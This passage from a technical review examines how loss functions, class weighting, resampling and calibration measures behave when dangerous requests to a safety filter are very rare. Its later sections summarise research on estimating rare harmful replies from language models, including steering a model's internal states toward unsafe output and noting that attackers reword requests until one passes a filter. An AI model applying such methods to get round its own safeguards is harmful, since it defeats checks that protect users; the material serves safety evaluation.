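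Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with between 5 and 1,280 training images per class. They tested on equal numbers of images from every class. A network trained with cross-entropy had a recall of 66% on classes with more than 100 training images and 9% on classes with fewer than 20. The rare classes also had lower recall on the training images, so the network had underfitted them as well as generalising badly. The average probability it gave the rare classes across the training images was about 13% lower than their share of those images. A network with freely trained biases has no such gap at the minimum of cross-entropy, so incomplete training or a penalty on large weights probably caused it.

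### Class weights multiply the odds

The simplest remedy multiplies the loss on every dangerous example by a weight w. For a group of requests with true risk η, the average cross-entropy becomes

E(p) = −wη log p − (1 − η) log(1 − p).

Setting the slope to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = w × η/(1 − η).

Multiplying the loss on each dangerous example by w makes the model's predicted odds of danger w times the true odds. With w = 1,000, a true risk of 0.0001 becomes a prediction of 0.09, 0.001 becomes about 0.5, and 0.01 becomes 0.91. This holds for every proper loss, because the weight has the same effect as including each dangerous example w times in the training data.

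Weighting the dangerous class by w adds ln w to every logit, or 6.9 for w = 1,000. With unlimited data and a flexible model, this only moves the threshold. If the service chose w = 999, its threshold would move from 0.001 to exactly 0.5, and every decision would stay the same. Subtracting ln w undoes the shift without magnifying the logit's error, unlike the corrections for focal loss and label smoothing.

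When a model is too small to get every score right, class weights also affect which errors remain. With w = 999 and corrected scores, cross-entropy puts about 63,000 times as much weight on a threshold of 0.001 as on 0.5, versus 250 times without class weights. Class weighting is therefore a crude way to tailor the loss to low thresholds, and unlike the extreme Beta losses, it still gives a usable gradient at a score of 0.5. But it also counts a safe request mislabelled "dangerous" 999 times.

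### Resampling and the correction for a changed base rate

Developers can change the mix of training examples instead of weighting the loss. Random oversampling repeats dangerous examples until the classes are the same size, and random undersampling discards safe ones. SMOTE creates artificial dangerous examples at random points between a real dangerous example and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class.

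For the service, oversampling gives the same loss on average as a class weight of 9,999, but the training runs differ. With weighting, most batches contain no dangerous requests, and the few that do produce very large gradients. With oversampling, about half of every batch is dangerous, but the network trains on each of the 100 dangerous requests about 10,000 times as often as on any given safe one, which makes memorisation more likely. Undersampling avoids this repetition by keeping only 100 safe requests and discarding the other 999,800.

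To correct the scores of a model trained on an altered mix, let π_train be the share of dangers in training and π_use the share in use. Then

odds in use = reported odds × [π_use/(1 − π_use)] / [π_train/(1 − π_train)].

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless requests outputs a 0.99 probability of danger for a request. The output odds are 99 to 1, and the training odds are 1. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous in use, the odds of danger there are 1/9,999, so the corrected odds are 99/9,999 = 0.0099 and the corrected probability is about 0.0098. About 99 in 100 requests with this score are therefore harmless, even though 0.99 looks like near certainty of danger. They are still worth flagging if the threshold for the corrected probability is 0.001, which corresponds to a model output of about 0.91.

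Zhu and colleagues state that the formula assumes each class looks the same in training and in use, with only the proportions changing. This assumption often fails for safety data. If hired testers wrote the dangerous examples and ordinary customers wrote the safe ones, the model may learn to recognise the testers' style, and adjusting the odds would not fix that. The operator also needs to estimate the base rate in use, and an estimate that is twice the true rate doubles the corrected odds.

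*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), which tested resampling on tree-based models, found that the correction also fails for SMOTE. The correction repaired scores after undersampling, but SMOTE changes what the dangerous class looks like as well as how common it is. Repairing scores after SMOTE requires labelled data.

### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment accounts for how common each class is during training. It adds β log N_c to the logit for each class c before computing the probabilities, where N_c is the number of training examples in the class and β sets the strength of the adjustment. It omits this term when the model is in use. With β = 1, the method is also called balanced softmax.

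In the service's two-class filter, the adjustment subtracts ln 9,999 = 9.2 from the danger logit during training. When the loss is at its minimum, the adjusted logit equals the logit of the true risk, so the unadjusted logit used after training is 9.2 higher. The output is then the probability of danger the model would give if the two classes were equally common. At the standard threshold of 0.5, the filter flags every request whose true risk exceeds the base rate of 0.0001. That would be right if a miss were 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm, but for this service it is 999 times as bad. Balancing the classes by any method weights a miss against a false alarm by the imbalance in the data, which need not reflect the harm each would cause.

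If the last layer has a freely trained bias, the added constant only changes that bias's starting value. Logit adjustment during training should therefore give nearly the same result as training normally and then shifting the logits.

### What balancing did to clinical risk models

Rare events are also a problem in medicine, where doctors need accurate probabilities to decide whom to treat. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues simulated 24 situations 2,000 times each, varying the size of the training set (2,500 or 5,000 patients), the number of predictors (3 to 24) and the share of patients with the event (30%, 10% or 1%). In each run they fitted logistic regression, with and without a penalty on large coefficients, to the original data and to versions balanced by undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE.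 They tested every model on 100,000 new patients with the natural event rate.

Balancing the training data did not improve the ranking of patients. Models trained on the original data never had a lower median AUC than models trained on balanced data, and undersampling often reduced it. With 2,500 patients and a 1% event rate, undersampling left about 25 patients with the event and 25 without. Unpenalised logistic regression with 24 predictors then failed to converge.

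The reported risks, however, were far too high. The calibration intercept is the constant added to a model's logits to correct them on average. Under the odds rule, balanced training should give intercepts of −0.85, −2.2 and −4.6 at event rates of 30%, 10% and 1%. The medians in the simulations were at or below −0.7, −2.1 and −4.5. At a 1% event rate, a patient with an average risk would therefore have a reported risk of about 50%.

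Refitting the intercept on the original data removed this average error but left a smaller one. Oversampling and SMOTE still tended to spread the predictions too widely, a sign of overfitting.

The same pattern appeared in real data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, about 20% of them malignant. Every method had an AUC between 0.79 and 0.80. At a threshold of 0.5, the models trained on the original data detected about 30% of the malignant tumours, and those trained on balanced data detected 69% to 75%. But lowering the original models' threshold to 0.19, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had much the same effect as balancing the data. At thresholds of 0.3 and above, using the balanced models to select patients for treatment was worse than treating nobody, because so many women with benign tumours scored above the threshold.

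The study did not cover events rarer than 1%, neural networks or class weights. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, cites later work that extends the result to other machine-learning methods, where recalibration did not always fix the miscalibration. It also cites an analysis of 1,566 models built on health databases, in which resampling generally inflated the predicted risks without raising the AUC. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review's own collection reported a measure of calibration, so SMOTE's popularity is little evidence that it produces accurate probabilities.

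*The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, however, found that SMOTE did little harm to calibration in tree-based models and that its gains in ranking usually outweighed that harm. Undersampling did much more harm, which grew steeply with the class imbalance.

### Why image studies report large gains

Researchers who train image classifiers on "long-tailed" datasets, which have a few common classes and many rare ones, regularly report that balancing helps. The table shows the recall, in percent, that Zhu and colleagues measured on ImageNet-LT. "Common" classes have more than 100 training images and "rare" ones have fewer than 20.

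| Method | Common classes | Rare classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 66.0 | 8.8 | 44.9 |
| Focal loss | 64.9 | 8.2 | 43.6 |
| Cross-entropy, logits adjusted after training | 61.4 | 28.2 | 50.3 |
| Balanced softmax (β = 1) | 62.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Logit adjustment with tuned β | 61.1 | 32.9 | 51.6 |

These gains are compatible with the clinical results because the studies measured different things. The image test contains equal numbers of every class, but the training data do not. A network that accurately learns the training frequencies is therefore biased towards common classes on this test, and any method that removes the bias scores better. The clinical study kept the natural event rate in its test data and measured ranking and calibration, which a change of threshold cannot improve. Balancing also greatly improved recall at a fixed threshold in that study.

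Studies in both literatures also found that a shift after training achieves most of the gain. On ImageNet-LT, adjusting the logits of a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy more than tripled its recall on rare classes. Training with balanced softmax instead raised overall recall by less than one point more, about the variation between runs. On two other large datasets, Places-LT and iNaturalist 2018, the two methods differed by at most 0.3 points. This is what one would expect if the adjustment mainly changes the starting bias.

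Tuning β brought a small further gain. On Places-LT, raising β from 1.1 to 1.6 increased recall on rare classes from 20% to 29% and reduced recall on common classes from 35% to 31%. Zhu and colleagues appear to have chosen β = 1.3 for this dataset based on recall on the test images, which would slightly favour the tuned version.

Part of the problem lies in what the last layer has learned. In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained networks with balanced softmax, then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on batches drawn equally from each class. Accuracy on rare classes rose on every dataset they tried. On ImageNet-LT it rose from 38.2% to 45.1%, but accuracy on common classes fell from 63.6% to 54.5%, and overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. They did not study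 calibration. In a filter, a similar drop in accuracy on the common class would mean many false alarms.

Adjusting the loss cannot make up for missing examples. Zhu and colleagues also used a dataset of 1,203 kinds of object, in which the largest class had 50,550 training images and the smallest had one. Average recall on the rare classes was 0.3% with cross-entropy, 2.4% with balanced softmax and 3.3% with the tuned version. The number of dangerous examples matters more here than their share of the data. A guard model trained on 100 million requests, 10,000 of them dangerous, has a hundred times as many dangerous examples to learn from as one trained on 1 million requests, 100 of them dangerous, though both datasets match the service's base rate.

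### Why focal loss does little for rare classes

Focal loss did not help the rare classes in the table, although it was designed for extreme imbalance. This is partly because it ignores how many examples each class has. Zhu and colleagues point out that common classes also contain many hard examples, which keep their full influence. A more basic reason is that doing well on a balanced test requires shifting predictions towards the rare classes, which focal loss does not do because its minimum picks the same most probable class as cross-entropy.

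Other comparisons had similar results, with some exceptions. The table shows percent accuracy on balanced tests after training on data whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest.

| Source and dataset | Cross-entropy | Focal, γ = 2 or unstated | Method that uses class counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terven and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 71.3 | 67.6 | 75.7 (balanced softmax) |
| Terven and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 37.3 | 28.3 | 40.7 (balanced softmax) |
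| Shinde and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 70.4 | 69.6 | 74.6 (class weights) |
| Shinde and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 38.3 | 38.4 | 39.6 (class weights) |

The last two rows come from Shinde, Shrey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Costs*. At a milder imbalance of 50 to 1, focal loss beat cross-entropy by almost two points on their CIFAR-10 test. They argue that class counts are also an incomplete guide, because some classes are harder than others. Aeroplanes look much alike, so a network can learn them from few images, whereas dogs vary widely. Their own loss, which adjusts to the network's uncertainty about each class during training, averaged 79.8% on CIFAR-10 over five runs. Dangerous requests are probably also hard to learn from few examples, since people can phrase the same harmful aim in many ways.

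Focal loss can still improve calibration on imbalanced data when a network is overconfident. *Calibrating Imbalanced Classifiers with Focal Loss* (Wang, Balazs and colleagues, 2022) reports this for a system that classified customers' reasons for returning products to an online shop.

### A low calibration error from a network that had learned little

An experiment in *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (Sarkar, 2026) shows how misleading expected calibration error (ECE) can be when some classes are rare in the training data. Sarkar trained small networks on artificial data with ten classes, the largest 30 times the size of the smallest, and tested them on classes of roughly equal size. Balanced accuracy is the average recall over the classes, so random guessing scores about 0.10.

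| Loss | Balanced accuracy | Cross-entropy on test data | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.164 | 2.295 | 0.042 |
| Class-weighted cross-entropy | 0.628 | 1.158 | 0.058 |
| Logit adjustment | 0.629 | 1.128 | 0.051 |

The network trained with ordinary cross-entropy had the best ECE of the three because its predictions were nearly uniform, so its confidence and accuracy were both low and matched each other. Its cross-entropy was barely better than ln 10 = 2.303, the value for a forecast of 0.1 for every class.

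Cross-entropy may have done so badly because of how Sarkar chose the final networks. Sarkar kept the version of each network with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, which were also roughly balanced. As a network learns that some classes are 30 times as common as others, its predictions on balanced data can get worse, even while it is learning to tell the classes apart. Sarkar may therefore have kept versions from very early in training. Developers who tune a filter on equal numbers of safe and dangerous requests risk the same mistake, unless they first correct the scores for the difference in base rates.

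### When weights stop mattering

The odds rule for class weights assumes that training reaches a minimum of the loss at finite logits. A large network that can label every training example correctly has no such minimum under cross-entropy, because the loss keeps falling as the logits grow. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) explains why the weights then lose their effect.

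Take one danger and one safe request, both on the correct side of the boundary, and call the distance of each logit from zero its margin, m. For large margins, cross-entropy is close to e^(−m). Multiplying the danger's loss by w gives

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)),

so a weight of 1,000 is equivalent to taking 6.9 off the danger's margin. If the two logits are 20 apart, the total loss is lowest when the danger has a margin of 13.5 and the safe request 6.5. The weight has moved the boundary well away from the danger. If further training stretches the gap to 200, the best margins are 103.5 and 96.5, and the boundary is almost back in the middle.

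As training continues, a linear model approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, which does not move that boundary. Adding a constant to the logits during training fails in the same way, because a shift of 9.2 has little effect on a logit of 100.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the exponential tail of cross-entropy and propose a loss that falls more slowly, as 1/m^α for large margins m. With α = 1, the best margin for the dangerous request is √w times that for the safe one. For w = 1,000 the ratio is about 32 whether the logits are 20 apart or 200, so the weight keeps its effect however long training lasts.

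They also prove that the best weight can be much larger than the imbalance. In a model with two clusters of high-dimensional data, one τ times as large as the other, weights of about τ³ balance the gradients of the two classes when α = 1. The test error then approaches zero as the data grow, while under the same conditions the boundary learned with cross-entropy is wrong at least one time in eight. For the service, τ³ would be about a trillion, which is too large to be practical.

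Their experiments used a milder imbalance. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on data with ten times as many cats as dogs, kept training after reaching 100% training accuracy, and tested on equal numbers of each. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Cross-entropy | Polynomial-tailed loss |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 60.5 | 56.4 |
| Weights equal to the imbalance | 57.8 | 60.4 |
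| The same weights raised to the power 1.5 | 57.4 | 63.0 |
| Weights equal to the imbalance, stopped early | 62.5 | 63.4 |

Weights improved results with the polynomial-tailed loss but not with cross-entropy. Stopping training early restored most of the weights' benefit under cross-entropy, and is simpler than switching to a new loss. After tuning, the polynomial-tailed loss reached 67.3%, about the same as cross-entropy with a logit adjustment three times the usual strength (66.9%). The logits in the cross-entropy run were evidently still too small to make the adjustment negligible.

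In one task, recognising hair colour in photographs of faces, discarding data to make the groups equal in size worked better than either loss. One of the four combinations of hair colour and sex had only 33 of about 3,250 training images. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination was 43% with weighted cross-entropy, 53% with the tuned polynomial-tailed loss and 72% with cross-entropy on equal-sized groups, although the last figure varied widely between runs. Equal groups remove the misleading link between sex and hair colour from the training data, a benefit that could not appear in the clinical simulations.

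Wang and colleagues measured only accuracy, and the scores from their loss are not ordinary logits. If the version they tested without tuning had unlimited training data, an input with a true risk of 0.001 would get a score of about −17.7, which the sigmoid would turn into 0.00000002. An operator who read that number as a probability would let through requests that the service should flag.

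## Can calibration on rare events be measured and trained for?

Suppose one in 10,000 requests to a service is dangerous. A model that assigns zero risk to every request misses all the dangerous ones, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.0001, the gap between its confidence of 1 that each request is safe and its accuracy of 0.9999.

### Measures that respond to a rare class

One problem with ECE is that it uses absolute differences. *TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) compares a model that predicts 0.49 when the true frequency is 0.50 with one that predicts 0.0001 when it is 0.01. The gaps are 0.01 and 0.0099, so the second model has a slightly lower ECE, although its prediction is too low by a factor of 100. The paper's alternative, test-based calibration error, checks each prediction against the labels in its bin. A prediction fails if the number of dangerous cases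 in the bin would be implausible were the prediction correct, and the error is the percentage of predictions that fail.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on how the model ranks requests, not on the probabilities it assigns. The operator sets a score threshold that flags a chosen share of safe requests, say 1%, and measures the share of dangerous requests that score above it.

The table applies these measures to the earlier example, in which all 100 dangers fall within a group of 10,000 requests. The test puts each distinct score in its own bin. When every request has the same score, the operator has to choose which 1% to flag at random.

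| Model's reports | ECE | Predictions failing the test | Recall at a threshold of 0.001 | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every request | 0.0001 | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.0001 for every request | 0 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.0001 in the group, 0 elsewhere | 0.0001 | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.01 in the group, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

An operator needs at least one measure of calibration and one of ranking. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that a model that always reports the class proportions, like the second model here, gets a perfect ECE of zero even when ECE is computed separately for each class. The third model ranks the requests perfectly, but its scores are so low that a threshold of 0.001 lets every dangerous request through.

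The test-based measure also depends on how the scores are binned. If all scores fell into one wide bin, every prediction of the fourth model would fail the test, even though all are exact. Matsubara and colleagues therefore choose bins that minimise the error in the estimated frequencies, within limits on bin size.

A reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against reported probability, is more informative than a single number. For a filter, it should show the danger score, with both axes logarithmic. Scores from 0.0001 to 0.001 then get as much room as scores from 0.01 to 0.1, and a tenfold error puts a point the same distance from the diagonal at any score. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at the average score in its bin rather than at the bin's centre, which matters a lot when a bin spans a factor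 of ten.

A formal guarantee that holds only on average can fail for a rare class. Conformal prediction gives each input a set of possible labels, and guarantees that the set contains the right label for a chosen share of inputs. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) applied it with a 90% target to chemical compounds, 8% of which had failed clinical trials because of toxicity. For those toxic compounds, the sets contained the right label only 4.2% of the time. On another toxicity dataset, giving each class its own threshold raised the share of rare-class sets containing the right label to 89.4%, but also increased the average set size from 1.12 labels to 1.49.

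### How many dangerous examples a test needs

Suppose a filter misses a share m of dangerous requests. The chance that it misses none of n independent test cases is (1 − m)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for m gives

m ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A filter that catches all 100 dangerous requests in a test could therefore still miss up to 3% of dangerous requests in general, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 would take a test with about 3,000 dangerous requests and no misses. At the service's base rate of one dangerous request in 10,000, finding that many in ordinary traffic would mean labelling about 30 million requests.

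Recall doesn't depend on the base rate, so developers can measure it on dangerous examples they collect or write. The resulting bound on recall applies only to dangers like those examples. It doesn't cover an attacker who keeps rewording a request until one version passes, because those requests are not a random sample.

Calibration is harder to test this way, because it does depend on the base rate. If a score of 0.001 is accurate, about ten of every 10,000 requests with that score will be dangerous. But a count of ten is consistent with any true risk between about 0.0005 and 0.0018. At a score of 0.0001, the same relative precision requires 100,000 labelled requests. Testing is also more important for rare classes, because calibration can get worse as a class becomes rarer. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025), three measures of miscalibration rose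 as one class became rarer, and the predicted probabilities became more inflated.

Small test sets can also hide real improvements. In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) studied conformal prediction on datasets with many rare classes and measured how well each method served its worst class. With fewer than about 35 test examples per class, they could not show an improvement even for a method that had seen the test labels. The median class in one of their plant datasets had three examples available. The figure of 35 is specific to finding the worst of many classes and isn't a general minimum. Still, a filter that shows no gain on 20 dangerous prompts may have improved.

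### Tail calibration for outcomes that have a size

Weather forecasters have studied rare events for longer, though mostly in quantities such as rainfall or wind speed. Each forecast is a probability distribution, F, where F(y) is the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than y. The standard calibration check computes F(y) for each observed outcome y. Over many forecasts, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

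Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that a forecaster can pass this check and still be unreliable about extremes. They call a forecaster tail calibrated if two conditions hold as a level L rises towards the largest possible outcome:

- Occurrence: the frequency of outcomes above L, divided by the average forecast probability of exceeding L, approaches 1.
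- Severity: among outcomes above L, the values of [F(y) − F(L)] / [1 − F(L)] become evenly spread between 0 and 1.

Under the second condition, if forecasts predict that half of all storms with winds above 20 metres per second will stay below 23, then about half of the observed storms above 20 should stay below 23.

Neither condition is enough alone. A forecaster who understates the probability of every outcome above some level by a factor of ten still gets the relative severity of those outcomes right. Conversely, Allen and colleagues construct a forecaster who draws each forecast's scale at random from the right distribution, without knowing the scale that applies that day. Extremes then occur as often as forecast on average, but the largest tend to come on days when the forecast scale is too small.

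Only the occurrence condition applies to a yes-or-no danger label, because the label doesn't record severity. In its weakest form, the condition requires the average reported probability to equal the base rate, so a filter that reports 0.0001 for every request satisfies it if that is the base rate. Allen and colleagues also define a stricter version that must hold given the forecast issued. A natural counterpart for a filter would require that, among requests with the same low score, the observed frequency of danger divided by the score is close to 1. Because this is a ratio, reporting 0.0001 for a risk of 0.01 is an error by a factor of 100. The severity condition would also apply if people labelled requests by how much harm they could cause.

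A model can have a good average score and still get the tail wrong, so the tail has to be checked separately. Earlier work proved that no proper score can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with a wrong tail, and Allen and colleagues build on that proof to show that using several scores together doesn't help.

### Training wind forecasts for the tail

Can training improve tail calibration directly? Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tried this on three-day wind forecasts for 124 weather stations in the UK. They counted speeds above 12.5 metres per second as extreme, which is about one observation in 40. All three of their models correct the output of a physical weather model:

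- a simple statistical model, in which the centre and spread of a bell-shaped distribution (cut off at zero) depend linearly on the inputs
- a neural network that predicts the centre and spread of the same kind of distribution
- a generative network that produces 250 possible wind speeds and assumes no particular shape.

The ordinary loss was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It adds up, over all speeds z, the Brier loss of the forecast that the wind will be no stronger than z. One alternative gave speeds above 12.5 six times the usual weight. The other added a penalty for tail miscalibration that combined the occurrence and severity conditions. The table shows the percentage improvement on later data compared with ordinary training, and negative numbers mean worse results.

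| Model and change to the loss | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical, weighted | +45 | −14 | −0.1 |
| Statistical, penalty | +65 | −187 | −4.8 |
| Neural network, weighted | +49 | +10 | −0.1 |
| Neural network, penalty | +2 | −16 | −0.1 |
| Generative, weighted | +49 | +1 | −0.2 |
| Generative, penalty | +57 | −42 | −1.0 |

The weighted score offers the better trade-off. It removed almost half of the tail miscalibration in every model and barely worsened ordinary forecasts. The penalty reduced tail miscalibration further in two of the models but always worsened overall calibration. The 187% deterioration was in the statistical model, which was well calibrated overall to begin with, so the loss was smaller in absolute terms than the gain in the tail. When Wessel and colleagues penalised only errors in severity, ignoring how often extremes occur,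 every other measure became much worse.

More flexible models did not solve the problem on their own. Wessel and colleagues trained each network 100 times with the ordinary loss, changing only the random elements of training. These versions had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely. A developer who trains several filters and keeps the one with the lowest average loss may therefore be choosing its behaviour on rare dangers almost at random.

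The more successful method has no direct equivalent for a yes-or-no label. With only two outcomes, the CRPS reduces to the Brier loss, so weighting extreme outcomes more heavily only multiplies the loss by a constant. The operator would have to weight probability thresholds instead, as in the tailored losses described earlier. A penalty for miscalibration at low scores could carry over, but estimating it requires several dangerous inputs in each batch. Even the wind study had to stop at events with a frequency of one in 40, because the data contained too few stronger winds.

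### Training on the worst cases

Other losses replace the average over all examples with something closer to the maximum. The simplest, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss over the worst fraction of examples.

For example, a model might score 1,000 requests for danger, giving 0.01 to 998 safe requests and 0.001 to both a dangerous request and a harmless one mislabelled "dangerous". The average cross-entropy is 0.024. The worst 1% consists of the two requests labelled "dangerous" and eight safe ones, with an average loss of 1.39. Under the ordinary average, the safe requests contribute a total gradient of 10 that lowers the model's bias, compared with a gradient of 1 from the dangerous request that raises it. Under CVaR, which averages only the worst 1%, just eight safe requests count, and their total downward gradient is 0.08.

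A mislabelled request gains as much influence as one that is actually dangerous. Label errors tend to have high losses, so they collect in the worst fraction of examples. This makes it even more important to check the rare class's labels by hand.

CVaR also changes the reported probabilities. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 requests in a group are dangerous, and we assume here that the model can recognise the group but can't tell which of its requests are dangerous. If the worst fraction is 1% of all 1,000,000 requests, it can match the group exactly, and the loss is lowest when the model reports the true risk of 0.01. If the fraction is 0.1%, or 1,000 requests, it contains the 100 dangerous requests and only 900 of the group's safe ones, so the best report is 100/1,000 = 0.1, which is ten times too high. At 0.02%, the best report is 0.5. Requests outside the worst fraction have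 no gradient, so nothing pushes the scores of harmless requests far below the group's. With a threshold of 0.001, the filter might flag everything.

Tilted losses are gentler. They replace the average with

(1/λ) log[average of e^(λ × loss)],

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on large losses. With cross-entropy, this weights each example's gradient in proportion to p_t^(−λ), where p_t is the probability given to the labelled class. For λ = 1, a danger scored at 0.001 has about 1,000 times the weight of a safe request scored at 0.01. This is generalised cross-entropy with a negative exponent, so it amplifies the surprising labels that the noise-robust version ignores. At the minimum,

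p/(1 − p) = [η/(1 − η)]^(1/(1 + λ)).

With λ = 1, every logit is half its true value, so a true risk of 0.001 is reported as about 0.03. Doubling the logits restores the true risk but also doubles any errors in them. For a filter that needs probabilities, a tilted loss is therefore safer than CVaR, which can give very different requests the same score.

CVaR and tilted losses are both forms of distributionally robust training, which minimises the highest average loss over a range of reweighted versions of the training data. CVaR on the worst 1% of examples allows any reweighting in which no example counts for more than 100 times its usual share. A tilted loss allows any reweighting but penalises those far from the original data. A third form reweights whole groups, such as topics or languages, and trains on whichever group has the highest average loss. A single wrong label has less influence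 in this form because the loss is averaged within each group, but developers have to define the groups in advance.

Losses for recall at a low false positive rate pair each dangerous request with the highest-scoring safe requests, say the top 1%, and penalise the model when the dangerous request's logit isn't clearly higher. Safe requests that already score low have no effect. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the loss, so the scores need calibrating afterwards. Labelling a real danger "safe" is especially harmful with these losses, because it is likely to be among the top-scoring "safe" requests, whose logits training pushes down hard.

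None of these losses can emphasise a danger that is missing from the data. Most of the service's batches contain no danger, so if the program computes CVaR separately for each batch, the worst cases are usually the safe requests with the highest scores. Training then mostly lowers those scores, and it may also lower the scores of real dangers that resemble these requests.

### Estimating risks too rare to sample

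Some failures are so rare that a test of practical size is unlikely to include one. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that if a failure's probability is far below 1/n, n random samples almost always contain no examples of it, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. They looked for ways to estimate such probabilities without simply drawing more samples.

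Their test used three small language models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words. For each combination, they chose 256 words or word fragments, each of which the model ranks first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They measured the true frequencies using about 4.3 billion samples, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

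Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution Q in which the failure is more common than in the original distribution P. Each failure counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, which keeps the estimate correct on average. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million, and Q makes the inputs that cause it 1,000 times as likely. Then 65,536 runs would contain about 66 failures, each counting as 1/1,000, whereas ordinary sampling would probably find none.

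The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find a failure. Wu and Hilton's main version splits the model's internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They did this partly because many estimates were zero, where their scoring loss is undefined. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero, so the adjustment was unnecessary. The importance sampling methods often found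 no failures and returned zero. A new method that breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones did best on two of the three models and tied on the third.

That ranking held when overestimates and underestimates by the same factor had roughly equal penalties. When underestimates cost much more, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method beat the new one, because it tends to overestimate. The loss used to judge an estimate therefore matters as much as the loss used to train a model. For a true risk of 0.001, cross-entropy penalises a report of 0.01 almost five times as much as a report of 0.0001. The loss Wu and Hilton used,

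r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate,

has almost exactly the opposite preference.

Developers could also use a good estimate of the probability of failure as a training loss, adjusting the model to make the estimate smaller. Wu and Hilton explain that with importance sampling this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them. Training on an extrapolated estimate could in principle reduce failures that no search can find. But Wu and Hilton studied only single-word outputs on artificial inputs, and they did not train a model this way.

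Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) later estimated the probability of harmful replies of realistic length in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful requests to models trained to refuse them. When Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. They also estimated such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling needed, by altering the model's internal states to make it less safe, sampling from the altered model, and reweighting the replies. Harmless rewording could change a request's probability of producing a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

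Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event without using the altered model. They pause generation at intervals, copy the unfinished replies that seem to be heading towards the event, and drop some of the others. They weight each reply to account for the copying, so a poor choice of which replies to copy or drop makes the estimate noisier but still correct on average.

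These methods estimate the risk of a single request, or of inputs drawn from a known distribution. A developer about to release a model wants to know the risk from the worst of the many requests to come. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts this from a small test set. It measures the probability P that each test request produces the harmful behaviour, even if no reply shows the behaviour. It then uses the ten highest values to fit a straight line relating −log(−log P) to the logarithm of the number of requests, and extends the line to larger numbers of requests.

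For example, suppose the highest P is typically 0.000001 among 100 requests and 0.0001 among 1,000. Then −ln P falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the highest P is about 0.002 among 10,000 requests and 0.017 among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using at most 1,000 test requests to forecast for as many as 90,000. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the values was too low 72% of the time. A similar extrapolation might use the lowest scores a filter gives to known dangers to estimate how often a new one would fall below the threshold. However, Jones and colleagues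 drew both sets of requests from the same source, and did not study what happens when people change their requests in response to the model, as attackers do.

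## Which losses do safety classifiers use, and can their scores be trusted?

Most guard models are fine-tuned language models, usually trained with cross-entropy. Although cross-entropy is a proper loss, the models' scores are often far from the true risk, especially on kinds of text missing from the training data.

### From a verdict word to a probability

A guard model reads an instruction, a safety policy and a conversation, then predicts the next token (a word or word fragment), which should be "safe" or "unsafe". *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two such guards with cross-entropy on the decision tokens alone, so the loss does not depend on how well they predict the words of the conversation.

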